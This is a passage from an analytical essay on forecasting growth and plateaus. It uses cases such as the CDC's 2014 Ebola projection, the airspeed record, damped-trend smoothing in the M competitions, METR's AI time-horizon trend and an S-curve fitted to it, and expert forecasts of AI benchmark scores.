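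If Liberia's weekly cases had been assumed to stay at their mid-September level of about 600, the forecast would have been a total of roughly 11,700 cases by 27 December, which is 46% too high. The projection was too high by a factor of 28. The model had done well over a short horizon, with estimates within 9% of the reported totals in both countries about two weeks after the last data used to fit it.

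The epidemic slowed because Liberia and its foreign partners opened treatment units and community care centres, burial teams buried more of the dead safely, and health workers taught people how to help the sick without catching the disease. *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (Washington and Meltzer, 2015) estimates that treatment units prevented 2,244 cases in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October. By then the country had reported 6,525 cases instead of the projected 23,000, so treatment units account for about a seventh of the difference.

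The timing also suggests that Liberians had begun to change their behaviour before most of the foreign help arrived. According to *Evaluating Subcriticality during the Ebola Epidemic in West Africa*, confirmed cases in Liberia peaked in the week of 1–7 September, almost three weeks before CDC published its projection. Counts of confirmed cases depend on how many samples laboratories can test, but CDC's wider count, which includes suspected cases, peaked soon after, in mid-September.

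Researchers found it hard to see at the time that growth in Ebola cases would level off. *Modeling the impact of interventions on an epidemic of Ebola* forecast no peak before the end of December and concluded that better contact tracing and infection control would not be enough to halt the epidemic. In *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia*, another group used a model in which burial practices and the share of patients in hospital could change over time. As late as 20 November 2014, Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues reported in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* that models differed on whether Liberia's epidemic was slowing.

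### The projection as a warning

CDC's defence is that it never predicted 1.4 million cases. Its *Questions and Answers* (2014) gave that figure for a scenario "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior", and Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as the planned measures took effect. Medical News Today quoted CDC as calling the estimates "a warning and a call to action".

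CDC also published scenarios in which the epidemic ended, and used them to estimate the effect of delay. Liberia's daily cases would peak at 1,335 if the expansion of treatment units began on 23 September, and at 4,178 if it began a month later. Officials could act on that comparison even if they doubted the projected total for January.

But Meltzer and colleagues also wrote that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months, and the January figure was for a date almost five months after their last data. *Ebola in West Africa*, a later account of CDC's work, credits the model with speeding up the American and global response. That may be true, and the faster response may have helped Sierra Leone, where confirmed cases did not peak until late November. But it cannot explain the peak in Liberia, which came before the projection was published.

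Like the Japanese HIV projections of the 1990s, this forecast failed because people changed their behaviour in a way that past case counts could not show. People have a strong reason to change their behaviour during an epidemic, and it gets stronger as cases rise. A forecaster could therefore have expected some slowdown without knowing when it would happen.

### The airspeed record

The official airspeed record has stood since July 1976, when an American SR-71 spy plane flew at 2,193 mph (3,530 km/h). AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers crewed aircraft that take off under their own power. The record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until 1955, then by 129 mph a year until 1965, when it reached 2,070 mph. At that pace, it would have reached about 3,500 mph by 1976 and would now be close to 10,000 mph.

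*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes this history as three or four generations of engine. Engineers improved each type until it approached its limits, and then a better type replaced it. The essay argues that a good engineer could have worked out the top speed of the last generation, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next one.

The physical limit is mostly heat. Air that a fast aircraft brings to a stop heats up to a temperature of

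T × (1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin and M is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At high altitude, where the air is at about -56 °C, this gives 117 °C at twice the speed of sound, 420 °C at the SR-71's record speed and more than 1,000 °C at five times the speed of sound. Aluminium, the usual material for aircraft, loses most of its strength well below 420 °C, which is why Lockheed built the SR-71 mainly from titanium. Heat also limits a jet engine, because its turbine can only withstand a certain temperature. The hotter the incoming air, the less heat the engine can add by burning fuel, and the less thrust it produces.

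Any aircraft designer in 1955 could have done this calculation. But it sets a limit only for a given type of aircraft, not for flight in general. In the 1960s, rocket planes dropped from a bomber flew about twice as fast as the SR-71, but they don't count towards this record because they did not take off under their own power.

The economic limit was therefore decisive. At a given altitude, the power needed to overcome drag rises roughly with the cube of speed, so flying twice as fast takes about eight times the power. Few customers would pay for that. Lockheed built only 32 SR-71s, and the US Air Force retired them in the 1990s. Passenger travel has even become slower. Concorde once flew from New York to London in under 2 hours 53 minutes. A British Airways 747, helped by a storm, set a new subsonic record of 4 hours 56 minutes, according to AirlineRatings' *British Airways 747 sets New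 York-London subsonic record*.

This limit is easier to identify now than it was in 1965. Britain and France were then developing Concorde, so demand for faster aircraft did not seem to have run out. A forecaster who trusted the limits of existing aircraft in 1955 would have been badly wrong. The record was then about 820 mph, and if it had risen by 16 mph a year, it would have reached only 980 mph by 1965, less than half the actual figure. To predict the plateau, a forecaster had to know the limit of the current technology and have a reason to think that nobody would replace that technology.

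### Damped-trend smoothing

Statisticians have compared forecasting methods on thousands of time series, and one of the most reliable methods in these comparisons assumes that every trend will fade.

The method belongs to a family called exponential smoothing. The name refers to the weights on past data, which shrink by a constant factor with age, not to exponential growth. The forecaster keeps estimates of the series' current level and its trend, meaning the increase per period. After each new observation, the forecaster moves the level part of the way towards the observed value, and the trend part of the way towards the latest change in the level.

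In the undamped version, known as Holt's method, the forecast h steps ahead is the level plus h times the trend. *Long Short-term Memory RNN* (2021) notes that such forecasts grow without limit, and gives the damped version:

forecast = level + (φ + φ² + ... + φ^h) × trend

Here φ is a number between 0 and 1 that the software usually estimates from the data. Each projected increase is φ times the one before. If φ equals 1, the result is Holt's method again, as *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) points out.

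Suppose the level is 100, the trend is 10 and φ is 0.9. The first projected increase is 9, the second 8.1 and the third 7.29. The sum of the powers of φ approaches φ/(1 - φ), which is 9, so the forecast approaches a ceiling of 190.

| Steps ahead | Damped, φ = 0.9 | Undamped | Constant growth of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| 5 | 137 | 150 | 161 |
| 10 | 159 | 200 | 259 |
| 20 | 179 | 300 | 673 |
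| Eventually | 190 | no limit | no limit |

The ceiling is very sensitive to φ. At 0.98, the sum approaches 49 instead of 9, and the ceiling is 590.

### Results from the M competitions

*Wielding Occam's razor* (2021) calls damped-trend smoothing very robust and hard to outperform. Much of the evidence comes from the M competitions, which the statistician Spyros Makridakis started more than 45 years ago. Entrants receive the earlier part of each series and forecast the rest, which the organisers hold back.

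The third competition, M3, used 3,003 series from business, economics, finance and demography. Its conclusions resembled those of the first two, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition*. The most accurate method overall, Theta, also weakens the trend. It fits a straight line to the whole series, extends that line, and averages it with a flat forecast, so the projection has half the line's slope.

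The M4 forecasting competition, which used 100,000 time series, allows a direct comparison of damped and undamped trends. Löning and Király (2020) reran its standard methods in *Forecasting with sktime*. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the midpoint between forecast and outcome.

| Series | Number | Undamped trend | Damped trend | No trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 17.0 | 15.4 | 16.4 |
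| Quarterly | 24,000 | 10.7 | 10.1 | 10.6 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 15.4 | 13.5 | 13.6 |
| Weekly | 359 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.0 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Hourly | 414 | 28.0 | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| All | 100,000 | 14.2 | 12.7 | 13.1 |

Damping reduced the error by about a tenth overall. It helped most on hourly series, where undamped forecasts extended a brief trend over two days, and made almost no difference on daily ones. For yearly series, the kind most like solar capacity or birth rates, the gap of 1.6 points between damped and undamped forecasts is probably a little too large, because Löning and Király's undamped forecasts were less accurate than those in the original competition, where the gap was about 1.2 points.

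Forecasts that ignored the trend did nearly as well as those that damped it, and clearly better than those that extended it in full. But on yearly data, the forecasts without a trend were the worst of the three under a second error measure, which compares each error with the typical past change in the same series. The damped forecasts were the best on both measures.

The likely explanation is noise. A trend estimated from recent data partly reflects chance, and when a series has just risen quickly, chance has, on average, pushed the estimate up. Extending the whole trend assumes that this chance growth will continue. The effect should be smaller when past growth has been steadier.

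Results from a more uniform set of data fit this explanation. *Generalising about univariate forecasting methods* compares methods on a collection of telecommunications series and on the 1,001 series of the first M competition. Robust Trend, which projects a steady trend and gives little weight to outliers, was the most accurate method for the telecommunications series. On the more varied competition series, damped smoothing and smoothing without a trend were both more accurate than Robust Trend.

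### Which forecasts people remember

The competitions are also better evidence than famous cases because their organisers chose the series before anyone knew which method would do well. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* has a "Hall of Fame" of predicted plateaus that did not appear, including those in the UN's birth rate forecasts and the IEA's solar projections. These forecasts are on the list because they failed, so the list cannot show how often such forecasts fail.

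Suppose forecasters make 1,000 plateau forecasts and 800 are right. If people remember one in ten of the failures but only one in a hundred of the successes, they remember 20 failures and 8 successes. Plateau forecasts then appear to fail 71% of the time, although the true rate is 20%.

Nobody appears to have counted plateau forecasts, so we don't know how often they are wrong. Correct ones are easy to overlook. A 1976 forecast that the airspeed record would hardly change for 50 years would have been right, but nobody would have had a reason to write about it. The slowing of life-expectancy gains in rich countries is also less famous than the earlier predicted limits that life expectancy exceeded. Failed extrapolations also get more attention than correct ones, and the projection of 1.4 million Ebola cases is well known because those cases never occurred.

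### What the competitions imply for exponential growth

The M4 results do not show that a damped forecast beats the constant-growth benchmark, because Holt's undamped method forecasts a constant yearly increase rather than a constant growth rate. In the earlier example of a quantity that had just risen from 100 to 120, a constant yearly increase gives 320 after ten years, compared with 743 at constant growth and 237 for the damped forecast with φ at 0.9.

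A forecaster can also damp the growth rate instead of the yearly increase, by applying the same formula to the logarithm of the series. In this example, the forecast for year ten becomes 349, and the forecast eventually levels off at about 620. Results from M4 suggest that such scales may help. The version of Theta that Löning and Király call the best statistical method in the competition first transforms each series to a scale between linear and logarithmic. On yearly data this cut the error from 14.4 to 13.2, almost as large a gain as damping gave. The transformation also evens out the noise, so the gain may have little to do with exponential growth.

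The competitions also tested short horizons. M4's yearly forecasts covered six years, and the typical series had 29 years of history. With φ at 0.9, damping removes 30% of the projected increase over six years and 60% over 20, so a method that is accurate at six years can still be poor at 20.

The error measure also matters because it can't exceed 200%. A forecast that is too low by a factor of ten scores 164%, and one that is too low by a factor of 100 scores 196%, so a few enormous underestimates would hardly change an average over 100,000 series. But a planner who has to build hospitals or power lines based on one series would care whether its forecast was too low by a factor of ten or 100.

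Damped smoothing is therefore a good default for forecasting a few periods ahead when the forecaster knows only the series' past values. The competition's averages are weaker evidence for series that have grown at a steady rate for many years, because few economic series do this and the published tables don't report them separately. Someone could rerun the competition on only those series, chosen by their early data, and compare damped forecasts with constant-growth forecasts.

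## AI time horizons: an S-curve fitted in February 2026

AI time horizons are one of the few series that have grown at a fairly steady rate for years. The non-profit METR has measured them for systems released since 2019. Early in 2025 it reported that they were doubling about every seven months.

In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, challenged this trend in a preprint, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They argued that the data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. Within three months METR had measured AI systems at several times the S-curve's ceiling.

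### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks to AI systems and to skilled people, and a program scores the answers. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people needed when they succeeded. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of relevant experience on average but don't know the project, much like a new hire. The time the AI system takes is usually several times shorter and does not count toward the task's length.

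For each AI system, METR then fits a curve that relates the probability of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is one hour and β is 1. The system then succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The plot of p against the logarithm of t is also a logistic curve, but it describes one AI system at one moment and is not evidence about whether horizons level off over time.

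The 50% is an average over tasks that differ a lot. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

### Doubling times from seven months to three

METR next plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date, fits a straight line and calculates the doubling time from its slope. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

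In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR (2026) compares the doubling times from both suites. The last column shows the factor by which horizons would grow in a year at the newer rate.

| Systems released | Old suite | New suite | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
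| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(For the oldest systems, METR kept the old estimates in both columns of the first row.)

The new suite shortened the later doubling times because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time of 89 days therefore partly reflects which tasks METR added. It is also based on few systems, and growth measured from just before a spurt will look fast. The 95% interval for the period since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which excludes the earlier doubling time of seven months.

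A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, summarised the faster trend as about tenfold growth a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, usually on problems with checkable answers) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Ge and colleagues raised the much stronger possibility that time horizons would stop growing, not just grow more slowly.

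### The fitted S-curve and its ceiling

Ge and colleagues used METR's old-suite results for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2, released in February 2019, to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. They fitted

h = γ × σ(δ1 × d + δ2)

where d is the release date and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-x)). This is the ordinary logistic curve, with γ as the ceiling and δ1 as the early growth rate. They chose the three parameters that minimise the squared error in h.

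The paper does not state the ceiling, but it can be estimated from the inflection point, where a logistic curve is at half its ceiling. The fitted curve reaches that point on 6 June 2025. METR's old-suite estimates were 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The curve must therefore have been at about 100 minutes in early June, which puts the ceiling near 200 minutes.

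METR had considered logistic curves and rejected them. It sees no sign that exponential growth is slowing, and it points out that early data can't show where growth will level off. Ge and colleagues, whose own fit puts the inflection point in the past, object that METR's original paper put it far in the future without showing the fit in detail.

Both results can come from the same data. On a logarithmic scale, the horizons lie close to a straight line, so they show no levelling off for an S-curve to fit. On a linear scale, the fit depends mostly on the latest few systems, which lay close to a straight line between late 2024 and late 2025.

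### Why the smaller error is weak evidence

The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27.4, compared with 339.9 for METR's exponential. With horizons measured in minutes, the typical misses are about 5 and 18 minutes.

Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve by minimising the same error they then used to score it. METR minimised a different error, because it fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. On Ge and colleagues' measure, a curve that gives GPT-4 twice its old-suite horizon of 5.4 minutes adds 29 to the total squared error, while one that misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by only 10% adds about 300. On METR's logarithmic scale, the first miss is much the larger one.

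A logarithmic score would have penalized the S-curve heavily, because a curve that levels off near 200 minutes and rises steeply enough to match the 2025 systems puts GPT-4's horizon at well under a minute.

The S-curve also has three parameters to the exponential's two, which would give it an advantage even on a common scale. A rough refit suggests that much of the gap comes from the difference in scale. METR's January update lists old-suite horizons for eight of the 15 systems, and an exponential fitted to those eight on a linear scale has a mean squared error of about 100. That is still worse than the S-curve's error, but much closer to it than 339.9.

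The data were too imprecise to support even a fair comparison. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and called it an on-trend improvement. Its January table lists 173 minutes for the same system on the old suite, 11 minutes more. A curve that misses the points by an average of five minutes is partly fitting noise, because the uncertainty in the points is far larger than that.

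The data also did not include Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released it in November 2025 as well, and METR added it to its tracker on 19 December, almost seven weeks before the date on the preprint. Its old-suite horizon was 289 minutes, well above the S-curve's ceiling of about 200 minutes. The interval around that estimate, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, included the ceiling, so this one system did not refute the curve. But adding it without refitting the curve would have raised the mean squared error from 27 to about 500, even if the curve had already reached its ceiling by then.

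Ge and colleagues concede much of this. They call the comparison of errors unfair because the curves were fitted in different ways, and they note that every score is in-sample, meaning it was computed on the data used for the fit. They write that their goal is to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own." They consider continued exponential improvement plausible.

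Other parts of the paper make stronger claims. The abstract says that the data do not support exponential growth "even in shorter-term horizons", and the conclusion describes the increase as plateauing or possibly linear. A reader could reasonably take the June 2025 inflection point as a prediction, which can be tested against later systems even if it was not intended as one.

### Separate S-curves for base ability and reasoning

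The paper's second model has a mechanism behind it. Ge and colleagues divide an AI system's capability into what it owes to its basic training and what it gains from reasoning, meaning that its developers have trained it to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first such system in the data. The two parts multiply:

h = γ1 × b(d) × (1 + γ2 × r(d))

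Both b and r are S-curves that rise from 0 to 1, and the term with r applies only to systems that use reasoning. If γ2 were 10, reasoning could multiply horizons by at most 11. While r is tiny, the bracket is close to 1, so reasoning adds almost nothing. As r rises, reasoning can make horizons grow quickly, even after basic training has stopped helping.

When two quantities are multiplied, the growth rate of their product is the sum of their growth rates. If each doubles every year, the product quadruples every year, and if one then levels off, the product still doubles. A series can therefore look exponential for a long time even if every component follows an S-curve, as long as new components keep arriving. Ge and colleagues interpret METR's trend this way. In their account, larger models and more data drove growth until they became too expensive, and then reasoning drove it.

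They also prove a general result about a product of k such curves whose inflection points are spaced α apart. Before the first inflection point the product grows exponentially. Between the first and the last it follows approximately

exp(-(α/2) × (k - x/α)²)

where x is time. This is the rising half of a bell curve, the shape that Farr's law imposed on AIDS cases. Its growth rate falls steadily as one component after another levels off, and after the last one the product stops growing. The theorem does not provide evidence that AI capabilities will plateau, because the plateau follows from the choice of components that all have ceilings. Ge and colleagues say as much when they call the idea "baked into" the model. What they take from METR's data is the timing.

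The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The mean squared error was 203.7, compared with 2,874.7 for a version that replaced both S-curves with exponentials. The larger error is weak evidence against exponential growth. Setting γ2 close to zero turns the exponential version into METR's own curve, which has an error of 339.9, and a more flexible version of the same curve should not do eight times worse. The likely reason is that Ge and colleagues fitted these models to success rates on individual tasks but scored them on horizons in minutes, where an overshoot on the last few systems greatly increases the error.

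The product model and METR's exponential give similar horizons until about 3 July 2026. After that, the exponential keeps climbing while the product model levels off. Results from the first half of 2026 can therefore test the single S-curve, but they can't distinguish the product model from METR's exponential.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its tracker on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the preprint, and estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours. In May it added Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimate of at least 16 hours.

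The table compares these estimates with four forecasts. One is the S-curve with the ceiling of about 200 minutes. The other three are constant-growth benchmarks that start from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours in late November 2025. Each uses one of METR's three doubling times.

| Forecast | Early February 2026 | End of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve | about 3 hours | about 3 hours |
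| Doubling every 196 days | 6.5 hours | 7.8 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 7.4 hours | 9.8 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 8.8 hours | 13.4 hours |
| METR's estimate | about 12 hours (Opus 4.6) | at least 16 hours (Mythos Preview) |

All four forecasts were too low. The seven-month doubling time, which critics had attacked as too optimistic, gave about half of what METR measured. If it starts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last system that Ge and colleagues used, it gives only 3.8 hours for early February, hardly more than the S-curve. Over a few months, the two forecasts differed far less from each other than either did from the outcome.

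The change of task suite makes the comparison with the S-curve inexact, since Ge and colleagues fitted old-suite horizons and the later systems ran on the new one. The largest upward revision that METR reported was the 55% for GPT-5. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives about 310 minutes, or 5.2 hours, which is just below the bottom of METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6. (METR also corrected a statistical mistake on 3 March 2026 that had inflated some recent estimates. The figure of 12 hours dates from after the correction.)

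That interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the exact number is not very reliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." But the case against the ceiling rests on several systems. Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview all came out well above 200 minutes, though GPT-5.2's horizon was only about half that of Opus 4.6. It is much less clear whether horizons now double every three months or every four, because a single estimate that is wrong by a factor of two shifts a short trend considerably.

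People who expected fast growth also underestimated it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that in January she forecast a longest time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The 2019–2025 trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she had added a few hours in case growth had sped up. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours with ten months of the year left, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

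### Unequal steps and too few long tasks

METR warns that the task suite it used for these systems gives unreliable measurements of horizons above 16 hours. Estimating a horizon requires both tasks that the system can do and tasks that it cannot, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

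When an AI system solves nearly every task, an ordinary test score gets stuck just below 100%, which looks like a plateau in ability. Its time horizon, the task length at which the fitted success rate crosses 50%, instead becomes very uncertain, because the crossing lies beyond the longest tasks. The same uncertainty would make a real plateau at, say, 40 hours hard to detect.

Equal steps on METR's chart also may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time people need. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data. They found that it was close to a straight line in most places but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes,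 so a half-hour task is scarcely harder for an AI system than a three-minute one.

Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. Their curves also predicted success better on tasks left out of the fit. Predictions improved mainly for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the old and new methods give nearly the same results.

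None of this undermines the exponential rise in measured horizons, which Nguyen and Fithian explicitly do not challenge. The flat stretch affects the meaning of some of the growth more than the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system that does not depend on converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match).

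The relationship between task length and difficulty could matter more in future. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should follow the same straight line for tasks longer than those in the present suite. If difficulty barely rose between one-day and one-week tasks, a modest improvement in ability would raise horizons sharply. If difficulty rose steeply there, horizons would seem to level off even while AI systems kept improving at the old pace. A forecaster who saw horizons level off would have to check the tasks before concluding that progress had slowed.

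In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin also objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and has found that AI systems do worse on messier ones. If the cleaner tasks made every horizon too long by the same factor, the doubling time would not change. It would change only if that factor grew or shrank as tasks got longer.

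OpenAI's figures for real work allow a rough check. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. Putting these figures into METR's success formula, with β at 1 and task lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two ranges, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and between 2.4 and 3 hours in October.

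That is a fraction of the 16 hours or more that METR had already measured in the spring, but it implies a doubling time of four to five months, not far from METR's. These are a company's estimates for its own mix of tasks, and two dates are weak evidence of a trend. Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he finds that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

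### Newer evidence from METR and the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's assessment of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. It includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

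This is the first evidence from the period in which the product model and METR's trend diverge, and it favours the trend. But it is only a news summary of continuing exponential growth, and does not measure how far the product model missed. New long tasks may also have shifted the estimates, as they did in January.

The same update reported much weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. The component that Ge and colleagues call reasoning may therefore be growing quickly in some kinds of work and slowly in others, a difference that a single curve for "AI capabilities" would hide.

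The Epoch Capabilities Index is a second measure of AI progress, and it does not depend on how long tasks take humans. Any one benchmark can distinguish between systems only within a narrow range of ability, because a weak system and a much weaker one can both score 0%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines many benchmarks statistically to place AI systems on a common scale.

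METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, used the company's own version of the index. The scores of Anthropic's systems had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This speed-up came after the supposed inflection point of June 2025.

Index points have no natural unit, so a straight line on this index does not imply either constant absolute progress or exponential progress. Stretching the upper part of the scale could turn a steady rise into an accelerating one, but it could not make a flat line rise. The index is therefore better evidence against a plateau than for any particular growth rate.

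It is harder to tell whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the index, found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and AI companies have focused their training. It did not find acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML V2, but that test had only about a year of data from before reasoning systems appeared.

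METR's estimate for Anthropic includes unreleased systems. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, using public systems alone, one could instead argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate. Forecasts based on public releases use data that end several months before the companies' own.

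## Expert forecasts of AI benchmark scores

Since 2021, several groups have asked people to predict what AI systems would score on standard tests by a given date. AI researchers call these tests benchmarks, which are unrelated to the constant-growth benchmark. Most of the predicted scores were too low, and AI systems passed some of them within months.

Forecasters can predict scores that are too low without expecting progress to slow. They may expect steady progress but underestimate its pace, start from an outdated record or fail to foresee one large jump. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted slower growth and gave a reason, but most people who forecast test scores published only numbers, so readers have to infer from those numbers whether the forecasters expected a slowdown.

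### Why percentage scores flatten

A percentage score can't go above 100%, so it has to flatten eventually even if AI systems keep improving at the same pace. Converting scores to log-odds removes much of this effect. If p is the share of problems that a system solves, its log-odds are

ln(p/(1-p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 88% has 2 and 98% has 4. Scores below 50% have negative log-odds.

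If all problems on a test are equally hard and the best system's log-odds of solving one rise by 1 every year, a score of 27% will be followed by scores of 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 3, although the underlying improvement is steady.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025, later reached 48%, and stood at 97.6% in September 2026. In log-odds, these scores are -2.94, -0.08 and 3.71. The second increase is only slightly larger than the first in percentage points (50 against 43), but about a third larger in log-odds (3.79 against 2.86).

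The second step also compares two different tests, because Epoch AI issued a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026. Errors in a test can keep the highest possible score below 100%. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the organization found faults in two of the 48 problems then in use while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 15 of the 48. If a test marks correct answers to two of 48 problems as wrong, a perfect system scores 96%.

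Small changes in score also change the log-odds a lot near the ends of the scale. A system that misses one problem out of 43 has log-odds of 3.7, and a system that misses two has log-odds of 3.0. At 0% and 100% the log-odds are infinite. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which rounds the latest score to 98%, describes the test as saturated, meaning it has almost no room left to show further progress.

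Real tests mix easy and hard problems, which can produce a false plateau well below 100%. If half the problems are very easy and half are very hard, the score stays near 50% while systems progress from solving the easy half to solving the hard half. Converting scores to log-odds does not correct for this. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests and has no upper limit, still separates the leading systems. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

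### The 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the platform Hypermind for four AI benchmarks. The two best known were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, shared among 60 to 70 participants.

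The table shows the median forecasts for MATH and the best scores that systems achieved.

| Date | Forecast | Log-odds | Actual | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | – | – | 6.9% | -2.60 |
| June 2022 | 12.7% | -1.93 | 50.3% | 0.01 |
| June 2023 | 21% | -1.32 | 69.6% | 0.83 |
| June 2024 | 31% | -0.80 | – | – |
| June 2025 | 52% | 0.08 | over 97%, on 500 of the problems | about 3.6 |

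The forecast log-odds rise by between 0.5 and 0.9 in each period, with the largest rise in the last. Hypermind's forecasters therefore expected fairly steady progress, not a slowdown, but the pace they forecast for the first period was about a quarter of the actual pace. They had no earlier trend to extrapolate, because MATH was new and few systems had attempted it.

One system, Google's Minerva, caused nearly all of the first year's error. According to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), Minerva's result came out on the day the forecasts fell due and raised the record from about 7% to 50%. The forecast was 12.7%, which would have been too high if it had fallen due a day earlier.

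The other forecasts for June 2022 were closer. The best MMLU score was 67.5%, compared with a forecast of 57.1%. Forecasters were slightly too low on a video recognition test and slightly too high on a test of resistance to deliberately altered images. But two of the four results, those for MATH and MMLU, fell outside the 90% intervals.

Hypermind's software limited how wide an interval forecasters could enter, which explains some of the overconfidence but not all of it. Steinhardt had also paid for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record that used software without that limit. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

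### An expected slowdown that did happen

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The log-odds of the MATH score had just risen by 2.6 in less than a year, and another rise of that size would have taken the score to about 93%. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, both expected a much lower score. The actual score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, so he had been slightly too optimistic.

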